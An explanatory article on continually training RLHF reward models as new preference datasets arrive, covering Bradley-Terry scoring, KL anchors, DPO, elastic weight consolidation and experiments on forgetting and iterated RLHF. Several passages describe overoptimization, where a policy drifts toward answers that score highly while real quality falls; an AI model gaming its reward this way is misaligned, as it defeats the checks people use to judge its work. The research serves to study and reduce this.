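# Continual training of language-model reward models across successive preference datasets

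## Reward models, preference datasets and the ways to add new feedback

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons, so that answers people prefer get higher numbers, and then use those numbers to train a chat model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as tact, because most people can pick the more tactful of two answers even though few could define tact. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups proposed independently in 2011. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer finishing process for language models, which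 also includes instruction training and a newer kind of training on tasks with checkable answers.

Companies collect human comparisons in batches. After training on one batch and releasing a model, a company collects another because users have started asking about new things, the new model writes differently, or people's standards have changed. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies training on data that arrives in sequence. Its central problem is forgetting, a fall in performance on an earlier dataset caused by training on a later one.

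### One comparison and its score

A preference dataset is a set of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. In one invented entry, the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt. Answer A gives six steps, with a warning to test the cleaner on a hidden seam first. Answer B says, in one sentence, to blot the stain and soak the shirt in cold water with dish soap. The labeler picks A. The record usually doesn't include how much better A was, or why.

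A preference label is a judgment that people make under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Reasonable people can disagree about these judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired to judge answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

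The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, which is roughly the rate at which the InstructGPT labelers agreed. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B, and the correction to the score gap is almost three times as strong for B.

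The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The InstructGPT team fixed the offset by shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Because this offset is otherwise arbitrary, a score of 2.0 from last year's reward model and a score of 2.0 from this year's need not mean the same thing. A developer who wants to know whether an update did damage should check how each model orders pairs of responses.

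### From scores to a chat model

Standard RLHF has three stages. First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on those answers. Second, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, labelers rank them, and developers train the reward model on the rankings. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Third, the language model, now called the policy, answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. This stage requires prompts but no new human labels; InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for it.

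Left to itself, the third stage tends to go wrong. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of answers, and the policy can drift toward odd ones that score well and read badly. Researchers call this overoptimization: the scores keep rising while the quality they stand for falls. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the stage-one model. The policy then maximizes

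average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far one model's distribution over answers is from another's, and β scales the penalty for that difference. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely has its reward reduced by about 0.23 points.

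Separating the reward model from the policy lets developers test the reward model on its own, one of several advantages that Kaufmann and colleagues list. Developers can also update one and leave the other unchanged for a while. Ouyang and colleagues note that the second and third stages of their method, reward-model training and policy optimization, "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons collected on the best current policy, though most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models trained in the first stage. Later work calls this repeated process iterated RLHF.

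Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut that drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, which has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solve that for the reward, and it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses differences between answers to one prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on preference pairs. For our pair, with π for the policy and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), it is

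loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

So the policy contains an implicit reward model, and anyone with both the policy and its reference model can score any answer. With β at 0.1, for answer A to score one point higher than answer B, the policy's odds of A against B must be about 22,000 times the reference model's. Small changes in the probabilities of many tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes, can produce a ratio this large, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

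The implicit reward generalizes less well to unfamiliar data than an explicit reward model does. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data, using models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two performed about equally on held-out pairs from the training source. On pairs from other sources, the explicit reward model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit one lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at worst. The chat models showed a gap too. After two further rounds of DPO on new prompts, a policy guided by the explicit reward model beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons, against 11.1% for one guided by the implicit reward. These models were small by current standards, but the result is relevant to anyone reusing an old reward model on new data.

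In a second round of DPO, developers also have to choose which model to freeze as the reference, a choice that is easy to overlook in the first round. If they freeze the policy from round one, every implicit reward starts again at zero, and only the reference model's probabilities still reflect the first dataset.

### When a second dataset arrives

If a developer has trained a reward model on 100,000 preference pairs (dataset 1) and then collects another 10,000 (dataset 2), they can retrain on both datasets, fine-tune the existing model on dataset 2 alone, or fine-tune it on dataset 2 mixed with a stored sample of dataset 1 (replay). They can also train on dataset 2 with a penalty for moving away from the old model, or train a new version on dataset 2 and merge it with the old one, most simply by averaging their parameters (weight averaging). The training estimates below assume one pass through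 the data, which Lambert gives as the most common practice for reward models.

| Option | What the developer keeps | Pairs to process | Permission over dataset 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on both | All 100,000 old pairs | 110,000 | To store and reuse every pair |
| Fine-tune on dataset 2 alone | The old model | 10,000 | None beyond the original training |
| Replay 5% of dataset 1 | 5,000 old pairs and the old model | 15,000 | To store and reuse the sample |
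| Penalize movement | The old model, sometimes with an importance value for each parameter | 10,000, plus the cost of the penalty | None, if any importance values predate deletion |
| Merge weights | The old model | 10,000, plus a cheap averaging step | None beyond the original training |

The simple way to add a new preference dataset is to retrain the reward model on all the data collected so far. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that retraining on everything makes continual learning easy, but object to the computation and storage it requires and to the privacy risks of keeping all the data. The computation also grows with each round. With ten successive datasets of 10,000 pairs, a developer who starts over each time processes 550,000 pairs, compared with 100,000 if each dataset is used once. This may still be practical for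 a reward model. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion, and the policy needs its own update after the reward model changes.

Fine-tuning on the new data alone takes the least compute but has the worst reputation. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a small network on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The network averaged 43% accuracy after five passes over each task in sequence, compared with 89% when the data from all the tasks was shuffled together. A large pretrained language model is very different from a digit classifier, but size alone does not eliminate the problem. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, fine-tuned the language model T5-Large on a sequence of text tasks without special protection against forgetting.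 Its average performance was 34 with one task order and 56 with another, so the order alone can greatly change the result.

Replay and penalties are both meant to avoid that loss with less computation than full retraining. A replay sample can be small. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) kept at most 5% of the earlier data. More replay protects old performance better, but the computation required rises in proportion. A penalty can apply to changes in the model's outputs, as the KL term does, or in its parameters, with larger penalties for the parameters that mattered most for the old data. Elastic weight consolidation and memory-aware synapses are two ways to estimate each parameter's importance.

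Papers on training algorithms tend to pay too little attention to data permissions. OpenAI told users of its Playground, the web interface for early InstructGPT models, that their data could be used to train further models. It excluded data from customers who used the API in production, and it filtered personally identifiable information from the training prompts. A company without the right to keep prompts cannot replay them in later training. Deleting preference pairs also doesn't remove their influence from the weights of a model already trained on them, so continuing to train that model does little for a user who objects to the original training.

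### Measuring what an update keeps

Every option balances stability, the ability to retain what a model learned from earlier data, against plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) credits the idea of this trade-off to Stephen Grossberg's 1982 work. A heavier penalty on changing the model makes it more stable but slower to learn.

Researchers measure the balance by keeping a test set for each dataset and running all the tests after every round of training. Here are invented results for a reward model trained on three preference datasets in turn. Each figure is the percentage of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher.

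| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After dataset 1 | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| After dataset 2 | 74 | 72 | 58 |
| After dataset 3 | 65 | 69 | 71 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (65 + 69 + 71)/3 = 68.3%. It combines stability and plasticity in one number and measures only the final model.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer by taking the model's final score on each earlier test set, subtracting its score just after it trained on that dataset, and averaging the differences. A negative value means forgetting. Test set 1 goes from 70 to 65, a change of −5, and test set 2 goes from 72 to 69, a change of −3, so backward transfer is −4 points.

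Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the model's best score on each test set before the last round. On test set 1, the model reached its best score of 74 after dataset 2, so the loss is 9 points. On test set 2 the loss is still 3 points, which makes the average 6. The two measures differ because training on dataset 2 happened to help with dataset 1, and backward transfer counts neither that gain nor its later loss.

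A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy matters more for reward models than for image recognition, because the usable range is narrow. Guessing gets half of all pairs right, and InstructGPT's reward models reached only about 72% on their own labelers' choices. A fall from 74% to 65% erases more than a third of the model's gain over guessing.

All three measures also count the old test labels as correct. Suppose that people have changed their minds about 5 of every 100 pairs in test set 1, and that the model used to match the old label on all of them. A model that matched people's current preferences perfectly would then lose 5 points, and the measures would count this as forgetting. A preference that people no longer hold is a superseded preference, and the model should lose it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise choosing the model with the higher backward transfer when average accuracy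 is similar. For preference data, this advice is sound only while people still agree with the old labels.

### New topics, new answers, changed judgments

A new preference dataset can differ from the old one in its prompts. For example, users who once asked about removing stains may now ask about tax software. It can also differ in its answers, because a stronger policy now writes them and the old reward model has never scored anything similar. In both cases, the old comparisons may still be valid. If they are, one reward model could in principle fit both datasets, and a drop in accuracy on the old one would mean the model has become worse at judging those answers.

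Retraining on all the data is the safest choice against forgetting, but it can preserve outdated preferences when labelers' judgments change. In the wine-stain example, the prompt and both answers stay the same, but labelers have tired of six-step lists and now pick B. No single set of scores can agree with both the old and new labels. If dataset 1 holds 900 labels for A and dataset 2 holds 100 for B, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred. This puts A's score 2.2 points above B's, even though labelers now prefer B.

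New instructions can reverse which of two responses labelers mark as better, even if the labelers' own tastes haven't changed. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

Most experiments vary the prompts or the responses and keep the judging consistent. Lin and colleagues changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had judged. They changed the responses by having newer models respond to the same prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also separates shifts in prompts from shifts in responses. Results are harder to interpret when a reward model is trained on one public dataset and tested on another. For example, crowdworkers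 labeled HH-RLHF, a common dataset, while GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so a drop in accuracy between them may come from unfamiliar text or from disagreement between the judges.

In their 2024 survey, *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues distinguished adding new preferences to old ones from unlearning outdated notions, and found that nobody had yet explored such unlearning in preference learning. In a 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues made a similar distinction between alignment forgetting, where good behavior decays, and alignment conflict, where two norms cannot both hold. Most methods they reviewed address only forgetting, and they found no dedicated benchmark for conflicting norms.

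## What the mathematics predicts when preferences are learned in sequence

For an idealized optimizer, the choice of reference model in the second round of training determines whether the first round's preferences survive.

### The best policy for one reward

For a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective of standard RLHF is a sum over all possible answers y:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

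Rafailov and colleagues solve this by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the sum is the same as

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The products in square brackets don't add up to one, so divide each by their total, Z. The result is a proper probability distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

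Z does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

For two answers A and B, Z cancels, so the log odds of A against B under the new policy are the log odds under the reference model plus (r(A) − r(B))/β.

### Two anchors, two outcomes

Call the reference model in each round the anchor. Let π₀ be the original model, π₁ the policy after the first round and π₂ the policy after the second. The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". If the developer always anchors to the previous policy, then

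π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r₁/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r₂/β) ∝ π₀ exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

If the developer anchors each round to the previous round's policy, the policy after T rounds is proportional to π₀ exp((r₁ + … + r_T)/β), so every earlier reward still affects it. If the developer anchors every round to the original model π₀ instead, the final policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r_T/β), and only the last reward affects it. Starting the second round's training from π₁ doesn't change this, because an exact optimizer reaches the same optimum from any starting point.

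Suppose the original model gives A and B a probability of 50% each, and β is 1. The first reward is 2 points higher for A than for B, and the second is 1 point higher for B than for A.

| | Log odds of A | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.50 |
| After reward 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| After reward 2, anchored to the previous policy | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| After reward 2, anchored to the original model | −1 | 0.27 |

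The old preference weakens from 0.88 to 0.73 even with the previous policy as the anchor. A developer who wants to hold the first reward steady needs another constraint. *SPO* (2024) adds one to the second round, and its gradient analysis indicates that plain two-round fine-tuning can seriously degrade the first reward.

Because the rewards add, the order of the datasets also doesn't matter. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran et al., 2024) proves that training for helpfulness and safety one after the other, in either order, gives the same optimum as training for a weighted sum of the two. The developer sets the weight through β in the second round, and halving β doubles the influence of the second reward. The proof works only for this form of KL penalty because it relies on exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b).

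The paper tests the prediction on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The two training orders mostly produced comparable models, but the results differed noticeably at some settings, especially when safety came first and the second round's penalty coefficient was 0.01. The paper suggests that limits on what the model can represent or errors in the DPO optimization may be the cause, but it gives no definite explanation.

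### Matching the anchor to the reward model

The sum counts each dataset once only if each reward model reflects its own dataset alone. A developer who retrains the reward model on both datasets should be careful about moving the anchor to the previous policy, because doing so counts the first dataset twice. Suppose the retrained reward model still favors A by 1 point. Anchored to the original model, the policy chooses A with probability 0.73. Anchored to the previous policy, it reaches log odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95, which is a stronger preference for A than it had before the second dataset added evidence against A.

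*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) avoids this in the theoretical version of its algorithm, which refits the reward to all comparisons so far and keeps the original model as the reference model. Old preferences then influence the policy through the reward model.

The extreme case is using the same reward repeatedly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) shows that k rounds with a moving anchor have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match one long round at β = 0.06.

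This prediction was tested on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgment. The moving and fixed anchors produced similar scores on the training reward model, as the algebra predicted. The larger model's scores were clearly higher with the moving anchor, a difference in summary quality that the algebra did not predict. In the main comparison, the moving anchor's win rate against reference summaries was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% for a fixed anchor with a tuned β. The advantage did not carry over well to general instructions, where the moving anchor beat a fixed one at only one of three model sizes.

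According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), alignment practice almost always keeps the initial fine-tuned model as the anchor, whereas classical versions of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, use the previous policy. Moving the anchor during training may help. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, resetting the anchor after 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. A better starting anchor also led to a better final model.

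π₀ has no learned preferences, but it does have general abilities from earlier training, and a moving anchor lets the policy drift away from those. *Building Math Agents* describes a trade-off. Updating the anchor gave better results on the mathematics tests that matched the training data, while a stronger tie to the original model is known to reduce forgetting on other tasks. These experiments used one kind of reward throughout, so they don't test what happens when people's preferences reverse.

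### Why trained policies still forget

The exact solution treats each prompt separately and lets the policy take any distribution over answers. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves answers about tax software can also change the answer about the wine stain. A large network may be able to fit both datasets, but training isn't guaranteed to find parameters that do.

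The penalty also covers only the prompts in the current training run. On an old prompt where the new reward is the same for every response, the exact formula keeps π₂ equal to π₁. But in practice, if every prompt in the second round is about tax software, the KL term is never computed on the wine-stain prompt, so the policy could switch from A to B there without raising the measured penalty. *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) similarly notes that methods that use new data to estimate performance on old tasks work best when the two kinds of data are similar.

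Optimization is also inexact, which is a particular problem for DPO. If every label for a pair favors B, the DPO loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two answers grows. Enough training will therefore overcome the old 2-point advantage for A, whatever the value of β. *COPR* (2024) cites this weakening of the KL penalty as a motive for its continual-learning method. Stopping early limits the effect, but then the final policy depends on the number of training steps as well as on the rewards.

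### Old comparisons as a prior for the reward model

A reward model has no need of an anchor policy, but it faces the same question of how to use old information. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Let θ be the model's parameters, and D₁ and D₂ the two preference datasets. If the datasets are independent once θ is known, then

log p(θ | D₁, D₂) = log p(D₂ | θ) + log p(θ | D₁) + constant

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each parameter setting given both datasets. On the right, the posterior from dataset 1 acts as the prior for dataset 2. Expanding that posterior gives log p(D₁ | θ) plus the log of the developer's initial prior. For a Bradley-Terry model, −log p(D | θ) is the usual training loss summed over all pairs, so the sequential update has the same optimum as joint training on both datasets. Chen and colleagues likewise define the goal of continual learning as a low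 total loss over all tasks.

A developer who kept the exact posterior could therefore delete dataset 1 and lose nothing. This is easy when the only unknown is the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, because the posterior depends only on the starting prior and how many people chose each answer. The posterior for a network with billions of parameters has no such short summary.

### Elastic weight consolidation

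Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, replace the exact posterior with a bell curve centered on the old parameters, θ*. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so the prior becomes a squared penalty:

loss(θ) = loss₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here loss₂ is the loss on dataset 2, and Fᵢ is parameter i's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, which near the optimum measures how sharply the old loss curves as that parameter moves. The method, called elastic weight consolidation, pulls each parameter toward its old value, more strongly if the parameter mattered more to the old data. Using only the diagonal ignores interactions between parameters, but it makes the method practical because a 6-billion-parameter reward model needs 6 billion values instead of the full matrix's 36 quintillion. *On the Computation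 of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) treats λ as a setting that balances the old task against the new one.

With a third dataset, a developer can add a second quadratic penalty or combine the two penalties into one, since the sum of two quadratics is also quadratic. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) describes the online version as repeated Bayesian updating of a single posterior.

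Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With plain training, the network quickly lost accuracy on the first task. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, while elastic weight consolidation achieved both. They also found that similar tasks relied on similar parameters throughout the network. This could make reversed preferences hard to learn, because a reversed judgment about the same kind of answer probably depends on the parameters that the penalty protects.

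For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the Fisher value works out to

Fᵢ = average of p(1 − p) × (∂[r(A) − r(B)] / ∂θᵢ)²

where p is the predicted probability that A wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an evenly split pair but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. Strong old preferences therefore add little stiffness. This is reasonable for small changes, since a slight shift in scores barely affects a 99% prediction, but it breaks down for large ones. If an update completely reverses the 99% preference, the expected loss on that pair rises by about 4.5. The quadratic approximation, with λ at 1 and the score gap changing linearly with the parameters, puts the cost at only 0.42.

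### Memory-aware synapses

*Memory Aware Synapses* measures how much the model's output changes when a parameter moves, instead of how much the loss changes. For a reward model with score r, the importance of parameter i over N prompt-answer examples is

Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ |∂r(xₖ, yₖ) / ∂θᵢ|

and the new loss is

loss(θ) = loss₂(θ) + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The calculation requires no preference labels, so a developer could run it on recent prompts and answers that nobody has compared.

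In image-recognition experiments with sequences of two tasks, accuracy on the first task fell by 7.9 to 13.2 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.4 to 1.4 points with memory-aware synapses, and 0.8 to 1.6 points with elastic weight consolidation. In three of the four sequences, the two penalty methods also lowered accuracy on the second task by a few points. Each task had its own output layer, which made retention easier than it would be for a reward model that produces all its scores from one output.

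For networks with many outputs, the method also has a shortcut that measures changes in the squared size of the output. Using it in a reward model would be a mistake because the gradient of r² is 2r times the gradient of r, so adding 10 to every score would change the importance values without changing any predicted preference. Measuring the sensitivity of r(A) − r(B), as elastic weight consolidation already does, avoids this problem.

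### When perfect retention gives the wrong answer

Suppose 80% of 1,000 old comparisons favor response A over response B, but only 30% of 1,000 new ones do. In the pooled data, A wins 1,100 of 2,000 comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts that A is preferred 55% of the time. This matches neither period, and it still ranks A above B although 70% of the recent labels favor B.

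Exact Bayesian updating gives almost the same 55%, because it assumes that one fixed set of preferences produced both datasets. Better approximations of the posterior only bring the model closer to 55%.

Chance can't explain a fall of 50 percentage points, as the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. But there are at least two other possible explanations. People may have changed their minds, in which case 30% is the right prediction. Or the second batch may have come from a different group of users while the first group still prefers A, in which case a model that moves to 30% has forgotten a preference it should have kept. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so the developer needs other information to tell them apart, such as who the labelers were, what instructions they had, or how the original group judges the same pair today.

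Chen and colleagues argue that alignment methods have to reweight competing preferences instead of treating all old knowledge as equally reusable. If each old comparison counts for a quarter of a new one, the prediction drops from 55% at equal weight to 40%, and at zero weight it is 30%. Time-discounted DPO sets these weights by age, but someone still has to decide how quickly they should fall. The choice of anchor is even less selective, since it keeps or drops the first reward as a whole, including preferences that nobody has reconsidered.

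### Comparing scores across versions

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the arbitrary offset in each prompt's reward scores does not change the best policy. Adding f(x) to every answer's reward for prompt x multiplies every term by exp(f(x)/β), and normalization cancels that factor. The offsets therefore do not affect the sequential formulas above, but they can make a fixed cutoff unreliable. Suppose the old model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5, and the new model scores them at 3.1 and 3.6. Both scores have risen, but the new model prefers B. A developer who filters answers at 2.0 would go from rejecting both to accepting both. Subtracting the score of one fixed answer per prompt removes the offset. With B as the baseline, A's score goes from +1.0 to −0.5.

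DPO's implicit rewards add up across rounds:

β log(π₂/π₀) = β log(π₂/π₁) + β log(π₁/π₀)

A developer who has kept the original model can therefore recover the total reward from both rounds, even after moving the anchor.

Gaps between scores can be compared, unlike single scores, but they also reflect how consistently labelers agreed. An 80% majority corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points, and a 95% majority to 2.94. At the same β, the more unanimous dataset moves the policy's log odds about twice as far, whether labelers agreed more because their preferences were stronger or because their instructions were clearer.

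## Experiments on retraining the reward model as data accumulates

Fine-tuning a reward model on a second preference dataset can make it worse at judging the first, even when nobody's preferences have changed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in a side test in *CPPO*, a paper mainly about a continual-learning algorithm for the policy. They used human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, split by forum. Dataset 1 had 52,243 training comparisons from a forum about relationships. Dataset 2 had 40,291 from 28 other categories, including books, travel and cooking.

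A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model was trained on dataset 1 for five passes and then on dataset 2 for another five, without access to dataset 1. In the second stage, one version used plain fine-tuning and the other used memory-aware synapses, which penalizes changes to parameters that strongly affect the model's output.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy on relationship posts | Accuracy on other forums |
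|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 only | 1.3 billion | 74.4% | Not reported |
| Dataset 1, then plain fine-tuning on dataset 2 | 1.3 billion | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Dataset 1, then dataset 2 with memory-aware synapses | 1.3 billion | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Both datasets together | 6.7 billion | 76.2% | 75.9% |

Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on relationship posts by 4.7 points, about a fifth of the model's original advantage over guessing. The penalty halved that drop. It also lowered accuracy on the new forums by 0.14 points, less than the sampling error of about 0.2 points for a test set of that size. Sampling error can't explain the forgetting, but the paper gives only one figure per model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

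The model trained on both datasets is five times as large as the others, because Zhang and colleagues built it as a stand-in judge for their policy experiments. Comparing it with the other models therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of data. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on both datasets would have separated the two. The paper also omits the first model's accuracy on dataset 2, so the gain from the update is unclear. If that model already scored 73% on the other forums, plain fine-tuning gained two points there and lost almost five on relationship posts.

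The policy algorithm in the same paper assumes that updating the reward model barely changes its scores for answers to old prompts. With the penalty, the update reversed the model's ranking of at least 2.4% of the old test pairs. The share may be higher, because new errors and new corrections cancel out in an average.

Training for five passes over the data may have made the forgetting worse. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a chat model, describes reward models that memorized their data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass. Cohere trained its reward model in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 better ones, with a peak learning rate 13 times lower in the second stage. Cohere ordered the stages by quality instead of date, and did not report how the second stage affected accuracy on the first stage's data.

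### Four rounds of retraining

Training a new reward model each round avoids overwriting the old one. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small policy (410 million parameters) and even smaller reward models (70 or 160 million). A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human labelers. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for simulating RLHF.

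Each round has five steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold labeler picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers combine the new comparisons with whichever old ones they are keeping, and train a new reward model from the same base checkpoint as before.
4. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with those from earlier rounds.
5. They choose a starting policy and train it against the resulting reward for 6,000 steps.

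The experiments vary the last three steps. None of them continues training an old reward model, so they can't measure the kind of forgetting that Zhang and colleagues found. Information from earlier rounds survives only in stored comparisons, saved reward models or the policy. Most conditions had eight random seeds, but the one that used only the newest data and reward model and restarted the policy each time had four.

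Wolf and colleagues tracked overoptimization by comparing the reward model's scores with the gold labeler's as the policy moved away from the original model. They set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.0001, so the penalty was only 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 200 nats. Such a weak penalty did little to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model, which makes overoptimization easy to see but probably larger than it would be under a stronger penalty.

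In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original model. This collapse did not recur in later rounds when the policy restarted from the original model. When all the comparisons were also kept, the gap between the reward model and the gold labeler narrowed each round. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

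Average scores can miss errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full score distributions, after rescaling both models' scores to the same mean and variance. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first. Part of that gap may be harmless, because rescaling doesn't remove the arbitrary offset that a reward model can give to each prompt.

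### Keeping all the comparisons

Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on the newest 1,000 comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. Training on all comparisons was already best by the second round, and in the final round its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, and allowing it to repeat prompts made little difference.

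By round four, however, the model trained on all the accumulated data had 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues connect its success to an earlier finding that larger training sets reduce overoptimization. When training sets were the same size, mixing in old comparisons made only a small difference, so most of the advantage may come from the amount of data. A test with 4,000 fresh comparisons would show whether old ones are as useful as new ones. Still, a developer who already has the old comparisons can add them without further labeling, though training takes longer.

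### Merging old reward models

A developer who can't keep old comparisons might keep the old reward models instead. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as the newest model alone, and neither matched training on all the data.

Larger reward models benefited more. At 160 million parameters, averaging the saved models' scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the all-data result by round four. Both methods run every saved model on every answer, so they need more compute each round, while a model with averaged parameters needs no more than a single saved model.

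Earlier work on WARM, which averages reward models' parameters, found more benefit from merging than this study did. Wolf and colleagues point out that their reward models, unlike those in the WARM work, were trained on answers from very different policies. The first-round model was not trained on answers like those of the fourth-round policy, so its scores may add little useful information.

### Recovering an overoptimized policy

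The safest starting policy was the original supervised model, even though restarting from it discards all earlier policy training. Policies that restarted from it improved every round. With the same method of sampling comparisons, continuing from the latest policy led to overoptimization again in the second round, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

A compromise is to move the starting point partway toward the latest trained policy by interpolating between their parameters. With this method, performance improved steadily on average, especially for the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

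The result of a 6,000-step run can depend on the starting policy, though an exact optimum would not. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers vary less after long training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy produces, so a better reward model is of limited use once good answers have become very rare.

### The effect of a fixed labeler

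The gold labeler is a fixed model that also scores the final policy, so a label from round one is still correct in round four. Old comparisons may be redundant but never out of date, which favors keeping all of them.

Suppose instead that a new labeler took over in round four and reversed the old one's preference for long answers. The pooled data would contain three old comparisons for every new one, so a reward model trained on it would probably keep the outdated preference. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons might work better, despite the smaller dataset. Changing the gold labeler between rounds would test this inexpensively, since it requires no human labels.

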